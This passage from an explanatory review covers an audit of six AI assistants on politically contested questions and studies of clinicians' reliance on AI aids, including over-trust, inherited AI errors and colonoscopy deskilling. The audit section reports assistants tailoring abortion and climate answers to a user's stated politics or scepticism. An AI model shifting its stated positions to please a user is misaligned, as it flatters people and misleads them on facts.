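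Timoneda's audit fills that gap with 7,500 scripted conversations with six assistants available in July 2026. A simulated user first revealed a randomly chosen political identity through small talk, then asked a question such as whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two language models rated each answer from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). Answers that only described both sides or declined to take a position counted as refusals.

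| Assistant | Refusals on abortion | Average position, from the lowest to the highest user group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 7% | 4.8 to 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 92% | Mostly moderate |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 85% | 0.1 to 4.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.1 to 8.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.7 to 8.4 |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | 100% | No positions |

GPT-5.5 gave strongly liberal users answers close to "legal in nearly all cases" and gave strongly conservative users answers closer to a compromise. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and in about 3% of its answers to everyone else. The companies that make them say they aim for neutrality, but both assistants treated liberal and conservative users differently, and the difference was much larger for GPT-5.5.

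The result for GPT-5.5 is the most reliable because it is based on hundreds of answers. Most of the other models took a position so rarely that their figures could partly reflect which conversations happened to produce one. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rated the answers and were also among the models tested, although Timoneda found that the main results were unchanged with either model's ratings alone. It is also debatable whether a balanced summary should count as a refusal, since many users and developers would consider it the best answer available on a question like abortion.

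An assistant's average answer can hide differences in what it tells different users. An assistant that tells half its users 2 and the other half 8 has the same average as one that tells everybody 5. Timoneda compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 and found that, with refusals scored as 5, the average barely changed (5.10 and 4.72). But Grok 3 shifted its answers towards both liberal and conservative users, while Grok 4.3 did so only for conservatives. The next version of any of these assistants may behave differently again.

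On climate change, where the science comes close to settling the answer, most of the assistants gave nearly the same answer to everyone. The main exception was Grok, which averaged 9.6 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus when it knew nothing about the user, and 6.8 with strong sceptics. All six assistants condemned Nazism, even to a user who sympathised with it. But all six adapted to the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so an inability to adapt doesn't explain the restraint most of them showed on abortion.

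Differences in how an assistant answers different users are not always a fault, especially on matters of taste such as food. The audit measured what the assistants wrote, not how it affected users' opinions, and testing for consistency requires deciding beforehand which facts about a user should matter. Two 84-year-old men with the same shadow on their X-rays might reasonably get different advice if one dreads hospitals and the other would risk almost anything for two more years at home. But both should be told the same chance of dying in surgery, however they seem to feel about having it.

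## What repeated use does to judgement

When a doctor uses the same aid for years, its failures may correct her trust in it, but only if they show up in the outcomes she sees and she notices them. Years of use could also change how she decides without the aid. She might pick up its tendencies, good or bad, or lose a skill she no longer practises.

### Doctors who saw the outcomes

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians would notice that an AI's labels were wrong. They recruited people online who said they worked as doctors and analysed results from 223 of them, 105 in one experiment and 118 in another. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease and could give them a drug that the instructions described as unproven. An AI had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the rest as less sensitive.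 For each patient, the doctor saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and then learned whether the patient recovered.

The patients' labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues take the correct rating to be the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

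| | Working drug, "highly sensitive" | Working drug, "less sensitive" | Useless drug, "highly sensitive" | Useless drug, "less sensitive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The doctors followed the labels when choosing whom to treat and still believed them after 60 patients. They also rated the useless drug almost as highly as the one that worked. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern among members of the public in 2025, so medical training seems to have given little protection. In the first experiment, doctors with a better opinion of AI did not follow the labels significantly more than the others.

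Some of the error may come from doctors judging the drug by how many of their treated patients recovered. Their ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70 in both experiments, and in both, 70% of treated patients recovered. A doctor who judges this way will give the same rating to a drug that works and one that doesn't, if the same share of patients recover with each. People can make this mistake without AI. The experiments had no group that worked without labels, so they can't show how much the AI contributed to the doctors' belief that the useless drug worked.

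### How following advice hides its mistakes

Acting on a label can also destroy the evidence that would show it to be wrong. Suppose 70% of all patients recover with a drug and 20% without it, but an aid has wrongly labelled half of them "unresponsive". Two doctors see 40 patients each. One gives the drug only to "responsive" patients, and the other ignores the labels and treats every second patient in each group. These are invented counts of how many would recover:

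| | "Responsive", treated | "Responsive", untreated | "Unresponsive", treated | "Unresponsive", untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor who follows the labels | 14 of 20 | No patients | No patients | 4 of 20 |
| Doctor who treats every second patient | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The doctor who follows the labels sees 14 "responsive" patients recover and only 4 "unresponsive" ones, so the aid looks excellent. But her results fit at least three explanations. The drug may work for everyone, or only for "responsive" patients, or it may do nothing while "responsive" patients get better on their own. She could treat a thousand patients this way without finding out which is true. Her colleague can see that the drug works equally well in both groups.

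On average, doctors in the experiments fell somewhere between these two. With the working drug, they left only about 3 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients would do without it. With the useless drug, they left about 25 patients untreated, about 18 of whom would have recovered. Those recoveries should have raised serious doubts about the drug, so hidden evidence can't be the whole explanation.

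The doctors had better reason to keep some faith in the labels than to believe in the useless drug, partly because the labels were harder to disprove. In the first experiment, the average doctor treated about 27 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 "less sensitive" ones. With groups that small, chance would make recovery rates differ by 20 percentage points or more about one time in six. A doctor who saw similar rates in both groups therefore couldn't rule out a real difference of that size, which is roughly the gap between the doctors' two ratings. Vinas and colleagues also acknowledge that the doctors probably assumed somebody had validated the AI.

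A hospital that doesn't know whether a label is any good can run a trial that randomly assigns treatment within each group. It could also show doctors a running tally of recoveries with and without treatment, although the experiments didn't test this. In diagnosis, the selective labels problem has the same effect, because doctors may learn only years later, or never, that a tumour the aid rated as harmless was dangerous.

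### Repeating an aid's mistakes after it has gone

A 2023 study by Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute found that people can also carry an aid's mistakes into decisions they make alone. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (2026), they used the same task to test whether warnings help. Participants looked at pictures of fictitious tissue and judged whether a patient was ill by deciding whether dark or light cells were more common. For the first 60 pictures, an AI suggested an answer. Its suggestions were correct for 50 pictures and wrong for the other ten, which all had one particular mix of cells, such as 40% dark and 60% light. Participants then classified 25 pictures without the AI, five of which had that mix.

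The first of the three experiments, with 175 students, compared two ways of describing the AI's accuracy. Some students read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, some that 80% were correct, and some read neither. The others, with 198 and 243 people, tested a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The table shows how often people gave wrong answers on the mix that the AI got wrong. (For the second experiment, the figures are averages of two versions of the task.)

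| Experiment | What people were given | Errors with the AI | Errors after its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| First | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| First | No accuracy figure | 29% | 19% |
| Second | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| Second | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| Third | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| Third | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| Third | Warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

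The third experiment gives the clearest evidence of inherited bias, because it included people who never had the AI. They made few mistakes, so the task was easy enough to do alone. People who had used the AI without a warning were still wrong 24% of the time after it was removed. On pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells, former users also leaned towards the AI's mistaken answer more than people who had never used it. However, they were tested immediately after losing the AI, so the experiment can't show how long the bias lasts.

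The evidence that stating an aid's error rate works better than stating its accuracy is weak. Vicente and Matute conclude that "20% wrong" protected people better than "80% correct", but those two groups did not differ significantly. The "20% wrong" group differed clearly only from the group given no figure, and only in the second half of the pictures with the AI. Reading "20% wrong" also did not lead students to give higher estimates of the AI's error rate. They later estimated it at 27%, compared with 35% among students who had read "80% correct". The actual rate was 17%.

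In the second experiment, the general warning roughly halved errors, both while people used the AI and afterwards. In the third, it made almost no difference while people used the AI. Vicente and Matute argue that it still reduced inherited bias, because afterwards only unwarned people made significantly more errors than people who had never had the AI. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the evidence for the warning comes mainly from the second experiment.

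In the third experiment, more than 80% of the people who used the AI said they had noticed errors, and on average they estimated the error rate at about 20%. But they seem to have had trouble telling which recommendations were wrong. A warning that described the difficult cases, such as "unreliable when the colours are nearly even", might therefore work better than a percentage, but the experiments didn't test one. People who followed the wrong advice more often also tended to rate the AI as more helpful, so a hospital can't rely on users' satisfaction to detect a biased aid.

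People can pick up useful lessons from an aid as well as mistakes. Vicente and Matute cite a 2024 case study by Kwong and colleagues, in which clinicians began to decide differently after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions. They had apparently guessed the criteria it used. If those criteria were good, the clinicians had learned something useful.

Vicente and Matute also cite research by Glickman and Sharot suggesting that people can learn from AI without being fully aware of it, and that using AI may strengthen biases they already have. The danger is greater when people's judgements also train the AI. A model that learns from majority opinion can turn a slight leaning among radiologists into a firm answer. If the radiologists then adopt that answer and their reports train the next version, the leaning will become a rule without any support from patients' outcomes.

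### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence that doctors get worse at working without AI after using it comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas, which can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced an AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. As part of a randomised trial, the centres then used the AI on some dates and not on others. The study compared examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced with those on days without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

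Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without it, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The drop of 6 percentage points (margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. In The Hospitalist, the researchers say the drop points to "a genuine change in behavior" because it appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors.

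The comparison can't show that the AI caused the drop, because the researchers didn't randomly assign patients to the periods before and after the centres introduced it. The later patients were younger and more often male. The researchers could adjust for those differences, but they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy. They also had no comparison centres that never introduced AI, which might have shown a similar drop over the same winter.

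Doctors may also have missed more because they were busier. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 before the AI to 1,382 after it. The real increase was probably larger, because the second figure leaves out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the AI arrived. The researchers were surprised that the drop was greater in centres that had started with higher detection rates, but chance would produce some of this pattern. If a centre's starting rate was high partly through luck, it would tend to fall anyway.

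Even if the AI was responsible, the doctors may not have lost any skill. According to Scientific American, the researchers think that continuous exposure to AI can make clinicians "less motivated, less focused". A doctor who is used to seeing growths marked on the screen might look less carefully without the marks, but still be able to find the growths if she tried. Three months is also a short time in which to lose a skill these doctors had built up over an average of 27 years.

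### A follow-up, and signs that aids can teach

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often a doctor found at least one polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) of 5 millimetres or more.

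| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. After it was removed, neither group was significantly better or worse than at the start. The 36.3% is high mainly because the doctors who found the most polyps did most of the later examinations, so it isn't good evidence of a lasting gain. Allowing for differences between doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as before (an odds ratio of 1.03). Three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was removed, too few to conclude much from their individual results.

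For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93, with a margin of error from 0.76 to 1.12. This makes a drop as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 unlikely, but a smaller drop is still plausible. The fixed order of the stages is another weakness, because the less experienced doctors reached the last stage about two years after they began, and ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill.

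The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Norwegian measure ignored polyps under 5 millimetres, and Sánchez describes a trial in which much of the benefit of AI came from finding adenomas of 5 millimetres or less. A drop in detection confined to such small polyps would hardly show in the Norwegian figures, and it would fit the unchanged number of advanced adenomas in Poland. The Polish doctors were also still using AI on other days, so they may have been less vigilant when it was off. The Norwegian doctors knew they no longer had it and may have gone back to looking for polyps themselves.

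Some evidence suggests that aids teach their users. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with an AI later performed better colonoscopies than doctors who trained conventionally. But the study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so differences in talent or teaching could explain the result. At Leeds in the 1970s, doctors' unaided diagnoses improved while they received feedback from a computer and worsened again after the feedback stopped. An aid that tells people how they did may teach more than one that only marks the answer on the screen, but these studies are too different to establish this.

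### Measuring an effect that changes with use

Most trials of decision aids aren't designed to detect any of this. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 dealt with changes in people's behaviour as they used the aid. They propose measuring four separate effects. Suppose that, after six months, doctors who have never had an aid diagnose 70% of cases correctly. Doctors using it for the first time get 80%, doctors who have used it all along get 76%, and doctors who have just lost it after six months get 65%. With these invented figures, the effects are:

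| Effect | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use against no use | 80 − 70 = +10 |
| Habituation | Constant use against first use | 76 − 80 = −4 |
| Global | Constant use against no use | 76 − 70 = +6 |
| Skilling | Sudden loss after constant use against no use | 65 − 70 = −5 |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate effect and habituation. If a trial reported only the +6, readers wouldn't know that the aid had become less useful over time and that doctors now did worse without it. But the four figures wouldn't show why. Habituation could be negative because doctors accepted the aid's mistakes more readily, or because they had begun to ignore good advice. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviewing the doctors to find out.

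Many trials decide at random, case by case, whether the doctor sees the aid. Each doctor then uses it for only some cases and never gets as used to it as she would in normal practice. Wang and Baiocchi work out the resulting error for a simple model in which people agree with the aid more and more as they use it. In a long trial, the error in the estimated global effect approaches

error = −(1 − p) × (2a − 1) × g

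where p is the share of cases with the aid, a is the aid's accuracy, and g is how much constant use would raise agreement with it. Suppose half the cases have the aid, it is right 80% of the time, and constant use would raise agreement by 20 percentage points. The error is −0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 = −0.06, so the trial underestimates the benefit by 6 points. Agreement rises by only 10 points in the trial instead of 20, and each extra point of agreement with this aid is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points of accuracy.

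That model assumes that using the aid doesn't affect unaided work. If it does, a trial can make a harmful aid look helpful. Imagine that doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients before an AI arrives. A year later, they find them in 26% with the AI and 22% on days without it. A trial comparing days with and without the AI would report a gain of 4 percentage points, even though doctors found more adenomas before the AI arrived. The bail experiment in Wisconsin also assigned the aid case by case. According to Wang and Baiocchi, its researchers found no carry-over from one decision to the next but acknowledged that their test may have been too weak to detect it.

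Wang and Baiocchi's solution, which they call a stepped double wedge design, is to randomise the people who make the decisions. Some always have the aid, some never do, some start using it at different times, and some stop at different times. Comparing people who have just stopped with people who never started gives the skilling effect, which case-by-case randomisation can't measure without extra assumptions.

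The new design's drawback is that it needs many decision-makers. In the simulations where agreement grew with use, it estimated the global effect more accurately than case-by-case randomisation only with at least 175 decision-makers when habituation was strong, and about 3,700 when it was weak. It also relies on the aid staying the same throughout and on colleagues not influencing one another. Randomising whole hospitals can help with the influence of colleagues, but studying a chatbot that adapts to its user, or changes with each new version, would need a different method.

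### Separating lost skill from lost attention

A colonoscopy trial that followed this plan could settle much of the argument about the Polish result. It would need about 800 unaided examinations per group to have a good chance of detecting a drop from 28% to 22%, and more in practice, because examinations by the same doctor tend to have similar results. The researchers would also record how many patients each doctor saw per day, to tell whether the AI had changed the workload.

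Researchers could test whether doctors had lost skill or only attention by asking them to look for growths in recorded examinations where experts already know what is there. Those who had only stopped concentrating should do well when they know it is a test, but those who had lost skill should still do badly. Following both groups for several months without the AI would show whether their ordinary work recovered, and how fast. Trainees should have a separate comparison, because people who learn with an AI may never acquire a skill that experienced doctors only have to maintain.

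The same trial could test for inherited bias if the researchers found a type of growth that the AI regularly misses. If doctors inherit that bias, those who had used the AI for a year should miss that type more often on their own than doctors who never had it.
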